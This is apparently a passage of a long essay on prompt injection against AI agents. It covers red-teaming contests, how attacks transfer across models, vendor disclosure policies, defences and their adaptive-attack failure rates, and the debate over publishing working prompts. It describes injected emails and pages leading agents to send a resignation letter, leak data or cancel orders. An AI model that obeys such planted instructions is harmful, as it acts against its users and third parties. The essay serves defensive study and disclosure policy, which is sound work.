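The newest round, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offers $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 in late 2025. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring it, and that new scenarios appear each week until 2 November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest's targets as production agent harnesses, the software that companies put around a model when they sell it. The results should therefore show more about attack chains in real products than those of earlier rounds did.

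Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies. Kahn writes that these sometimes use models without their safeguards, and that the testers are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. The best entrants in the public arena can earn invitations to paid testing work, so some people who learn to attack models in public may later do it confidentially.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

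If an attack string works on only one model, publishing it endangers only that model's users, and the company may be able to train the model against it before publication. A string that works on most models endangers people whose suppliers may never have heard of it. Dziemian and colleagues measured how often attacks work across models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

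| Attacks that had first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat a weak model seldom worked on a strong one. The earlier competition provided similar evidence and also showed that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about those results, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks work across different models.

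Some of this overlap may arise because entrants who break one model naturally try the same idea on the next, which Dziemian and colleagues warn could inflate the rates. The 44 attacks on Opus are also a small sample. But a few texts worked across many scenarios and models. One entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, and these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The paper describes them only in outline, to prevent misuse.

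These rates support Gray Swan's decision to withhold most of its attack strings. The 95 attacks it published had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed models, which only their makers can run. Publishing the 44 attacks on Opus would have exposed users of every other model in the test. The 95 may still do some harm. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run a copy, and Alibaba cannot fix those copies remotely. Attacks on Qwen also often work on other weak models.

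Private reporting is also harder when an attack on one company's model can work on another's. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gives the complete data only to the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Google might therefore not receive a string that worked on Claude, even though it would probably work on Gemini too. Google's customers are similarly exposed if a researcher reports such a string only to Anthropic.

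### A government exercise without a published report

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had earlier run its own exercise. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. NIST never released its January 2025 report on the exercise, reportedly for political reasons.

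Gray Swan withheld most of its attack strings but published the success rates, the method and a general description of what worked. Developers did not get even a general description from the NIST exercise, though that would have helped them most and attackers least. The makers of the systems may have learned of the results privately, but their customers had no way to act on them. The reported reason for withholding the results was unrelated to whether attackers would have copied them.

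NIST has since changed its practice, at least for this kind of work. Its AI center, CAISI, co-published the results of Gray Swan's late 2025 competition and recommends such events as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

### Which injections companies accept

A competition covers only the systems its organisers choose. A researcher who finds an injection in any other product depends on the rules of the company that sells it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied those rules at 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, and left out businesses that only put another company's chatbot on their website. They then searched bounty platforms and the vendors' own sites for policies on reporting flaws, and recorded what each policy accepted or excluded. The study covers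 policies up to August 2025.

The study's main percentages are shares of different things.

| Finding | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 36% have no public channel for reports | 96 of 264 vendors |
| 18% mention AI flaws or AI products | 48 of 264 vendors |
| 91% accept flaws defined by the damage, such as access to another customer's data | 29 of 32 mentions in policies |
| 71% accept prompt injection | 10 of 14 mentions in policies |
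| 27% accept jailbreaks | 3 of 11 mentions in policies |

Among 264 vendors, there were only 14 mentions of prompt injection, ten of them favourable. At most about 4% of vendors therefore explicitly invited reports of it, so the 71% does not mean that most vendors accept such reports. Vendors that did not invite them may still accept some. If an injection reads another customer's files, a researcher can report it as unauthorised access to data, which none of the policies that mentioned such access excluded. The report has a better chance of being accepted if it describes what the attacker obtained than if it describes how the model followed the injected instructions.

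The companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws are more of a problem for injections. Eight vendors wanted a clearer effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five excluded problems that a tester cannot reliably reproduce, and many injections are hard to reproduce. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Two vendors, including OpenAI, excluded problems they could not patch. OpenAI wrote that such issues "cannot be fixed directly".

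Google rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. Indirect injection may be just as infeasible to prevent, but it can affect other people. Companies that accept injection reports seem to give more weight to the harm to the victim. One policy accepted a flaw only if the model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data. Under that rule, the hidden line about accordions in a soup recipe would earn nothing, while a line that made the agent delete the user's mail would qualify. Stealing mail without changing the mailbox would fit the wording less well, though it would presumably count as access to data.

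Piao and colleagues put Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not OpenAI, among the nine vendors that encouraged AI reports most actively. Google had a separate channel for abuse reports and judged them by likely impact and probability. Microsoft had revised its terms for AI flaws more often than any other vendor, and published a table that ranked the flaws by severity. Anthropic said it actively sought reports on Claude's safety.

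Rewards varied less than the rules. Among 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary flaws. A researcher who submits a valid report may still get nothing if someone else reported the flaw first, as Ayush Paul learned from Anthropic.

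Piao and colleagues also used archived pages to trace how the policies changed. They found few changes about AI before 2023. Seven companies revised their rules that year, and at least 20 did so in 2024. These dates need some caution, because the study has Asana, a maker of project management software, accepting "prompt injection" by name in June 2020, more than two years before Willison coined the term.

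### Legal protection for testers

Testing somebody else's product can break its terms of service and, in some countries, computer misuse law. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the others. In total, about 54 vendors offered one, or roughly one in five of those they studied.

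A safe harbour protects researchers only from the company that offers it. To test an indirect injection, they have to put text where an agent will read it, perhaps on a third party's site, whose owner is not bound by the safe harbour. Other people's agents may read the text too. Competitions avoid both problems by simulating web pages and mailboxes, but a simulation may leave out whatever makes the real product vulnerable.

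Researchers can also lose their accounts, because a company that monitors its models for misuse may be unable to tell an honest test from an attack. Without an account, a researcher cannot finish the test or check the fix. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend independent researchers for research done in good faith. A company might reasonably worry that attackers would claim the same protection when caught, so it matters a great deal who decides what counts as good faith.

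In 2025 Longpre and a larger group added proposals for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone it affects. The last proposal fits the evidence on transfer best. If a string that beats one model works on most of the others, all of their makers need to be told, and most existing policies leave that to the finder. But each additional recipient could leak the string, a risk Levy warned about with closed groups.

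### Whether an injection belongs in the CVE catalogue

The CVE catalogue numbers publicly known software flaws so that vendors, customers and scanning programs can refer to the same one. In 2025, Microsoft issued an entry, CVE-2025-32711, for an email injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its title includes the phrase "information disclosure vulnerability", which describes what the victim loses and does not mention the model. So an injection can get an entry when it is part of a breach in a particular product, but people disagree about whether a model that merely tends to obey injected text should have one too.

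Piao and colleagues describe two views of AI flaws. In the first, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it reaches a database or a language model. In the second, AI flaws are a separate kind because they come from patterns the model learned from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. People who hold the second view may want separate rules for reporting these flaws.

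The competition results suggest that entries for models or for individual strings would not be very useful. Every model that Gray Swan tested was vulnerable, so every model would need an entry, and no company could close its entry by releasing a fixed version. Entries for strings would soon fill the catalogue, since fewer than 500 people found 8,648 successful attacks in about three weeks. An attack chain is a better fit, because it belongs to one product and the vendor can close it. Entries for chains would not show customers that attacks succeed 17 times as often on one model as on another, but customers can learn this from published test results. Organisers therefore have a reason to name the models even when they withhold the strings.

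## What defences achieve, and whether the weakness can be fixed, 2024 to 2026

Reporting a flaw privately gives the company time to fix it, but with prompt injection it is less clear how the company should use that time. Developers can train the model to prioritise instructions by their source, mark untrusted text, check that text with a separate detector, or design the software around the model so that untrusted text cannot choose the agent's actions. The first three defences make an injection less likely to succeed, while a restrictive design limits the harm when one does.

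### Training, marking and detection

OpenAI's chain of command is a written ranking of the sources of instructions. To make a model follow such a ranking, developers show it injected instructions during training and teach it to continue with the user's task. Two published methods, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, use attacks that the researchers generated for this training. The model may learn to resist those attacks but few others.

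OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to invent new attacks on the company's browser agent. This attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

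A later attacker, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as the models it attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red earns a reward for making a defender fail, while the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. Without the task requirement, a model could earn its reward by ignoring everything it reads. In a copy of Gray Swan's indirect injection competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, far more than human testers did. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal, so neither attackers nor other companies that want to test their own models can use it.

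Marking takes much less work because it requires no training. Microsoft's spotlighting technique sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to reinforce the original task. David C says that even putting outside content inside XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets used to structure text, can help. The model can ignore all of these marks, just as it can ignore role labels.

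A detector is a separate, usually small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe before or after the main model processes it. If it finds an injection, the software withholds the text or the answer. A developer can add a detector to any product, but a strict one will also block harmless text.

Some detectors rely on a secret instead. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in that text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the untrusted text from the tools probably caused it.

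### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Developers of these defences often reported that almost no attacks got through. They had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attacker that did not take the defence into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

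The automated attackers built by Nasr and colleagues all work in a loop. The attacker proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, receives a score, and uses it to write the next version. One attacker used the internal calculations of the model under attack, another was a language model that learned from its scores, and a third kept the best texts and varied them. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most promising for each defence. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

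Two of the defences were meant to stop only jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time. The others were meant to stop prompt injection, and some of those were also meant to stop jailbreaks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the text or repeat the request | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
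| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| StruQ | Training | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how MELON worked |

People did even better than the automated search. On a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, as a group, succeeded every time.

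Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so they allowed a great deal of computing time. The 95% figure for spotlighting therefore does not mean that 95% of ordinary injections would get past it. The search against the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which an attacker who edits a web page would not normally see. Because the researchers followed each defence's original tests, the table does not rank the defences. They still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers.

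The results show that a company can learn little from blocking attacks that are already public. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. This weakens one argument for publishing attack strings, that defenders can use them to check their work, and strengthens the case for letting many people attack the defence itself. Nasr and colleagues published some of their successful attacks, arguing that developers would otherwise rely on defences that only appear robust.

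The study's criticism of training applies mainly to training on a fixed set of attacks. In earlier research on image recognition, models became meaningfully more robust when the attacks improved during training, but only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's GPT-Red follows this approach. The twelve defences in the study did not include any design that stops untrusted text from choosing actions, so its results don't show how well such designs work.

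### Success rates and the number of attempts

A company that reports a low attack success rate should also say how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic, for example, had reported a 1% success rate against an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls this a meaningful risk, and simple arithmetic explains why. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

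1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, an attacker who tries 392 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

| Independent attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent in practice. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks from a Gray Swan test succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten and over 99% within 100. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If no attack ever works in a third of the scenarios, for example, the average success rate can't exceed two thirds, however many attempts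 are made.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the product in which the model is used. The news site VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, a document describing a new model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Quoting only the coding result, or only the single-attempt rate, would give customers a very misleading idea of the risk.

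If an injection works 0.2% of the time, an attacker whose web page reaches 10,000 agents can expect about 20 successes. But an attacker who wants a particular company's files may have to send many emails to the same agent, which gives the company a chance to notice. David C advises developers to log what their systems do and investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine the attack. Blocking the attacker after ten failures can help as much as using a better model.

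### Figures for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that an attacker has an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts at a scenario against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. Gray Swan provided the 1,810 attacks, which came from its competitions earlier in the year and covered coding, computer use and other tools.

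More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests with model reports extending into November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models did best, Anthropic's were close behind, and an open-weight model from the chip company Nvidia did worst.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Safeguards | Source |
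|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Enabled | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Not stated | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Not stated | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Not stated | iAfrica |

Failure rates are safer to compare within one test than across tests, so the figures should not be taken to show that Astra is almost four times as vulnerable as Gemini 4 Argon. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's July figures for a Gray Swan test with the same limit of 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%. In OpenAI's September card, Sol's figure was 27.0%. The attacks or the settings had presumably changed, and they may differ again in the tracker. Within one test, the gap between Google's models and Nvidia's is far too large to be a matter of settings. Companies that run an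 open-weight model on their own computers have to supply many of the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, whose indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, Astra did only about three times as well as Sol. Part of the difference arises because the GPT-Red result is for single attempts and the Gray Swan result is for 15. But converting the Gray Swan result to single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, raises that improvement to only about 3.5-fold. A plausible explanation for the rest is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so they improve most against the kinds of attacks it tends to produce.

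Even Gray Swan's figures may be too favourable to the companies, because the test replays attacks that people wrote earlier without adapting them to Astra. But the figures exaggerate the danger in another respect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages measure success in its tests, not the probability of a breach in a real product. A real attacker must first get their text in front of an agent that has something worth stealing.

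The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. This is a very good result, but 129 scenarios cannot rule out a small failure rate. With the usual 95% confidence limit, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, and that calculation assumes the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try in future, which they were not.

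PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test based on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise them. It says no other known test has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker also records some successes. Still, a model can look almost immune in a short browsing task and fail in a longer task, and Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap between coding and graphical interfaces.

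### Two official statements in December 2025

On 8 December 2025, David C wrote for the National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection attacks may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection ...". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Progress since then has not yet disproved either statement.

They give different reasons. David C's is that the architecture of language models has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program with special powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them on his behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the likelihood and effects of an attack but never eliminate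 the risk.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away secrets or access. Society has never eliminated fraud, but banks and customers can make it less profitable. OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before criminals do and to make successful attacks more expensive. It wants users eventually to trust an agent as they would a very competent colleague who knows about security. That is a high standard, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because such colleagues sometimes fall for scams.

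Neither argument is a proof. A future kind of model might represent the source of each word in a way that no wording can override, and Zverev and colleagues' experiment with rotated tokens was a small step in that direction. David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will find a complete remedy. But OpenAI's admission deserves some weight, because the company sells a browser agent and would benefit from telling customers that the problem is temporary.

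David C concludes that developers should assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker. He asks them to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to limit that damage with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for a job if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

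### CaMeL: planning before reading

David C cites a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on such designs. Their system, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, splits an agent's work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the page with the leek soup recipe and email the summary to his sister.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no web page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, obtains a summary, looks up the sister's address in the user's contacts, and sends her the summary.
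2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line and calls the tools.
3. To obtain the summary, the interpreter gives the page to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return an answer. The interpreter stores the answer under a name, and the planning model can refer to that name without seeing the text.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. If it computes something from that data, the result inherits the record.
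5. Before calling a tool that could do harm, the interpreter checks the record against security rules. If a rule forbids the call, the interpreter stops or asks the user for permission.

Suppose the page contains hidden instructions to search the mailbox and send the results to a stranger. The second model may treat these as genuine instructions, but it has no way to search the mailbox, and the program has no line that does so. The attacker can therefore alter the summary that the sister reads, but can't add a step to the program.

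The records are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing any step of the plan. If the user asks the assistant to send his tax return to the address in an accountant's email, the correct plan is to read the address and send the file. But a criminal who forged the email can supply his own address. The interpreter records that the address came from an email and that the tax return is private, so a rule can require the user's approval before the interpreter sends the return to that address.

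This protection makes the agent less able to complete some tasks. The planning model has to write its program before the page is read, and cannot freely revise it based on the page's contents. For example, the design prevents an assistant from doing whatever a landlord's email asks, even if the user wants it to. The loss is likely to be greatest in a browser, where an agent often has to read one page to decide where to click next. This helps explain why OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging.

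Someone also has to write the security rules. Rules that are too loose let data leak, while rules that are too strict block legitimate tasks or trigger so many permission requests that the user approves them all without looking. A design that controls actions also cannot detect a false summary, which may be the main danger for a user who relies on an assistant to compare insurance policies.

Other designs make a similar trade-off. Microsoft's FIDES blocks indirect injection deterministically using information flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. David C also recommends a simpler rule, which came out of a conversation between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that opens an email from a stranger would then lose access to the user's files,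 because the stranger has no access to them. This would also prevent the assistant from looking up a file to answer the stranger's question.

### What a company can fix

A developer can add a hard boundary without rebuilding the whole agent. Anthropic closed the route used in Ayush Paul's attack by changing what Claude's fetching tool could open. If the model still follows a hidden instruction to open a link, the tool blocks it. Perplexity later added a hard boundary to its AI browser, Comet.

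Some safeguards look like hard boundaries but depend on the model. OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as purchases. According to the Astra card, the deployed agent gets its policy on when to ask as instructions, which it has to interpret correctly. OpenAI tested this policy in simulated offices with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. With the policy, Astra still disclosed data it should not have in 4.5% of the relevant tests, about the same as without it. The tasks were deliberately difficult and did not test injections, but they show how telling a model to ask differs from writing code that will not send a message until the user presses a button.

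Ordinary code can be wrong too, as Salesforce's expired domain and Paul's attack on Claude showed, but Salesforce and Anthropic could each correct the mistake once they understood it. A restrictive design turns part of the prompt injection problem into ordinary software flaws, for which an embargo can have a clear end.

When a researcher reports that a model obeys a particular kind of text, it is harder to define when the problem has been fixed. The company can train a new version, as OpenAI did for Atlas, and this might reduce the attack's success rate from, say, 4% to 0.2%. The company might reasonably call this a fix, but an attacker with enough attempts could still get through. A researcher who has agreed to stay silent until the problem is gone may therefore never be able to publish. The researcher and the company could instead agree that the silence will end on a set date, or after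 a specific change such as removing the agent's permission to send mail without approval.

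## The dispute over publishing successful prompts, 2025

Some people in AI security thought such agreements made little sense when a report contained only a prompt that had worked. In April 2025 Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argued that researchers should share these prompts openly. In November Disesdi Susanna Cox, who sells training and consulting in AI security, argued that researchers should not publish them at all. Both assumed that nobody can patch prompt injection. Daniel Miessler, a security writer who also works in security, replied to Cox the day her post appeared, and the next day to his friend Joseph Thacker, who had argued that the injection is usually not the flaw that needs reporting.

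### Prompts as malware

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury (2025) objects to companies that ask researchers to report every successful prompt privately. If the company blocks the reported wording, he writes, someone will find another prompt that works, often on the same day. The company may still call the problem fixed, and its customers then worry less than they should. Bargury attributes the weakness to a design choice, because whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do for an attacker who takes control of it. He thinks customers need to see vivid examples of attacks before they can decide how much of this risk to accept, and he doubts that vendors will hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

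His team's results that summer illustrate the complaint. Bargury's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025) lists attacks on several companies' assistants, including one on ChatGPT that earned a $1,111 bounty and one on Microsoft's Copilot Studio that earned $8,000. Bargury marked both as fixed, but explained in brackets that the injection his team had used no longer worked. Attacks the team had demonstrated on Microsoft Copilot a year earlier still worked. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp, Slack Notifications Could Hijack Google Gemini on Android* (2026) reports that Google strengthened Gemini's defences after the security company SafeBreach published attacks using calendar invitations, and that a SafeBreach researcher then found a way round them. These cases support the claim that blocked prompts get replaced, but not that it usually happens within a day.

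Bargury proposes treating prompts like malware. A computer that can run any program can also run a harmful one, so nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. Defenders tell one another about a new virus as soon as possible, and they do not call malware "fixed" just because one sample is on a blocklist.

But defenders publicly share the malware's hash, as Bargury himself notes, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. An antivirus program can use the hash to recognise an identical copy, but nobody can use it to rebuild the file. The hash of a prompt would protect almost nobody, since adding a comma changes it. Defenders would need the prompt itself, which an attacker can use as it stands. Malware samples also tend to come from real attacks, so at least one criminal already has them, whereas a researcher may be the only person who knows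 a prompt he wrote. The comparison fits prompts found on hostile web pages much better than prompts that researchers invent.

Bargury still wants private reports about an agent's architecture, because vendors can make a risky choice without realising it. The choices he had in mind concern where data can flow. In July 2025 he explained that strict control over this was the only thing that had kept his team from taking over assistants without any action by the user. For example, Salesforce's Einstein displayed the customer records it found without passing them to the model, so instructions hidden in a record could not reach the model. Three weeks later he published an attack that worked on Einstein, but only against customers who had enabled an additional action. A vendor can act on such a report because it identifies a connection to remove.

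### Prompts as zero-days

Cox addressed her post, *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, to red teams, the people companies hire to test their systems by attacking them. OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping an opponent from learning useful things about your work. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes her argument at length. She wrote that disclosing successful prompts "does nothing to make anyone safer" because there is no fix, and that training a system to resist even 50,000 prompts probably leaves a nearly infinite number of variations. Attackers, however, can automatically vary one published prompt until something works. She concluded that a red team with a public library of test prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

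Cox calls this conclusion mathematical. It rests on Cox and Bunzel (2025), *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, which is mainly about programs that classify images. An attacker can make such a program misclassify a picture by altering the picture slightly. Earlier research had found that these altered pictures lie in large connected regions, and that the regions for different models overlap. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a stand-in model and use it on the real one. Cox and Bunzel argue that nobody can map all these overlaps, so no test can cover every attack. They propose testing with several stand-ins, some similar to the real model and some not.

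If successful prompts also lie in connected regions, a published one would help attackers find more. This is plausible, but Cox and Bunzel did not test it on prompts or compare attackers who had published examples with attackers who had none. The closest evidence is an experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which a model wrote new attacks based on old ones and only a minority succeeded. So published prompts can serve as starting points, but, contrary to Cox's later claim, a slight variation will not "virtually always" succeed. Measuring how much the examples helped would also require knowing how many working attacks the same model could write without them.

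Cox's *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that for any guardrail there is a prompt that can break it. A guardrail is a filter or rule meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker will take to find such a prompt or how much a published prompt shortens the search. According to NIST, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming and continuous updates to guardrails, which he expects to make attacks far more difficult. Cox considers current red teaming "security theater" and guardrails hopeless. She recommends continuous monitoring based on a model of the threats to a particular system, an approach she also teaches in her course.

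Cox has been more willing to publish methods than prompts. Her *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026) sets out the steps for finding attacks with stand-in models, and she acknowledges that attackers can follow them too. She writes that the heads of AI security companies had ignored her warnings for more than a year, so publishing was her only way forward. Researchers in the 1990s gave much the same reason for full disclosure. If her method works on any AI system, as she claims, it could help a capable attacker more than an old prompt would. She must therefore think that publishing can help defenders enough to justify the risk, at least when it gives them a way of testing and not just another prompt.

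### Miessler's reply and the Metasploit comparison

Miessler restates Cox's argument in what he considers its best form. A prompt resembles a zero-day exploit because there is no complete patch for it, and security professionals already agree that nobody should release a zero-day exploit to the public immediately. He finds this nearly convincing. (People in security have agreed about it less than he suggests, as the history of Bugtraq shows.)

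The comparison with zero-day vulnerabilities has two weaknesses. People usually keep a zero-day secret only until a patch is ready, and a prompt may never get a patch. Zero-days are also scarce. Vassilev says that finding and using one has often taken the resources of a nation state, while the ways of hiding harmful intent in ordinary language are effectively limitless. Keeping one prompt secret therefore takes very little away from attackers.

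Miessler himself objects that defenders who understand how attacks work can build better controls, and that a control which removes 50% to 90% of the risk is valuable even though it is not perfect. He also argues that attackers do not depend on red teams for their ideas, because anyone who wants to attack on a large scale has long known how to combine and vary prompts automatically. He says that he and many others can now get a model to build such a system with a single request. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, likewise counts more than 2,000 automated systems for finding attacks and says that nearly all of them work. Schulhoff organised HackAPrompt, which published all of its prompts, so he is not neutral on whether publishing prompts does harm.

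Both objections leave something out. The 50% to 90% describes what controls achieve, not how much of that comes from publishing the prompts. Developers don't need to read the prompt that made an agent send an email to learn that they should require approval before it sends one. Automated tools still require some skill, computing time and access to the product, while anybody can copy a published prompt, as hundreds of Twitter users did with the recruiters' bot in 2022. Miessler is talking mostly about skilled attackers, and publishing prompts may help unskilled ones more.

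Miessler also thinks he has heard Cox's argument before, from people who opposed Metasploit, a free tool that packages known exploits as modules so that people who can't write an exploit can run one. Those critics said it would help attackers. Miessler asked his AI system to research the question, and it used more than 64 AI agents to argue over 24 claims on each side. He calls the results mixed but says they favoured the view that such information helps defenders more. A debate among AI agents may turn up good arguments, but it does not measure what happened to companies after Metasploit appeared.

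Metasploit may also have helped defenders for reasons that do not apply here. Administrators can run a module to check whether they installed a patch correctly, and a failed attack gives them a definite answer. A published prompt that fails on an agent shows only that this wording failed this time, which, as Nasr and colleagues found, is little evidence of how the agent will handle new attacks. So a library of prompts is most useful for finding obvious weaknesses. In *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Fussell, who leads the IBM team that simulates attackers and so is not hostile to offensive research, expects security researchers to become more selective in general about what they publish.

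Cox and Miessler disagree less in practice than their posts suggest. Miessler says that he and his friends never publish the exact prompts that worked on a client, although they may describe the technique, or the category if it is new. So he agrees with Cox about the most dangerous prompts. They disagree about publishing general collections of prompts, and about whether releasing a variation of a prompt that worked on a client is much safer than releasing the original.

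### Why Bargury and Cox reach opposite conclusions

Bargury and Cox agree that a company cannot patch prompt injection and that blocking one prompt leaves countless others. This premise rules out waiting for a fix as a reason for secrecy and helping the company make a fix as a reason to publish, but it does not by itself settle whether to publish.

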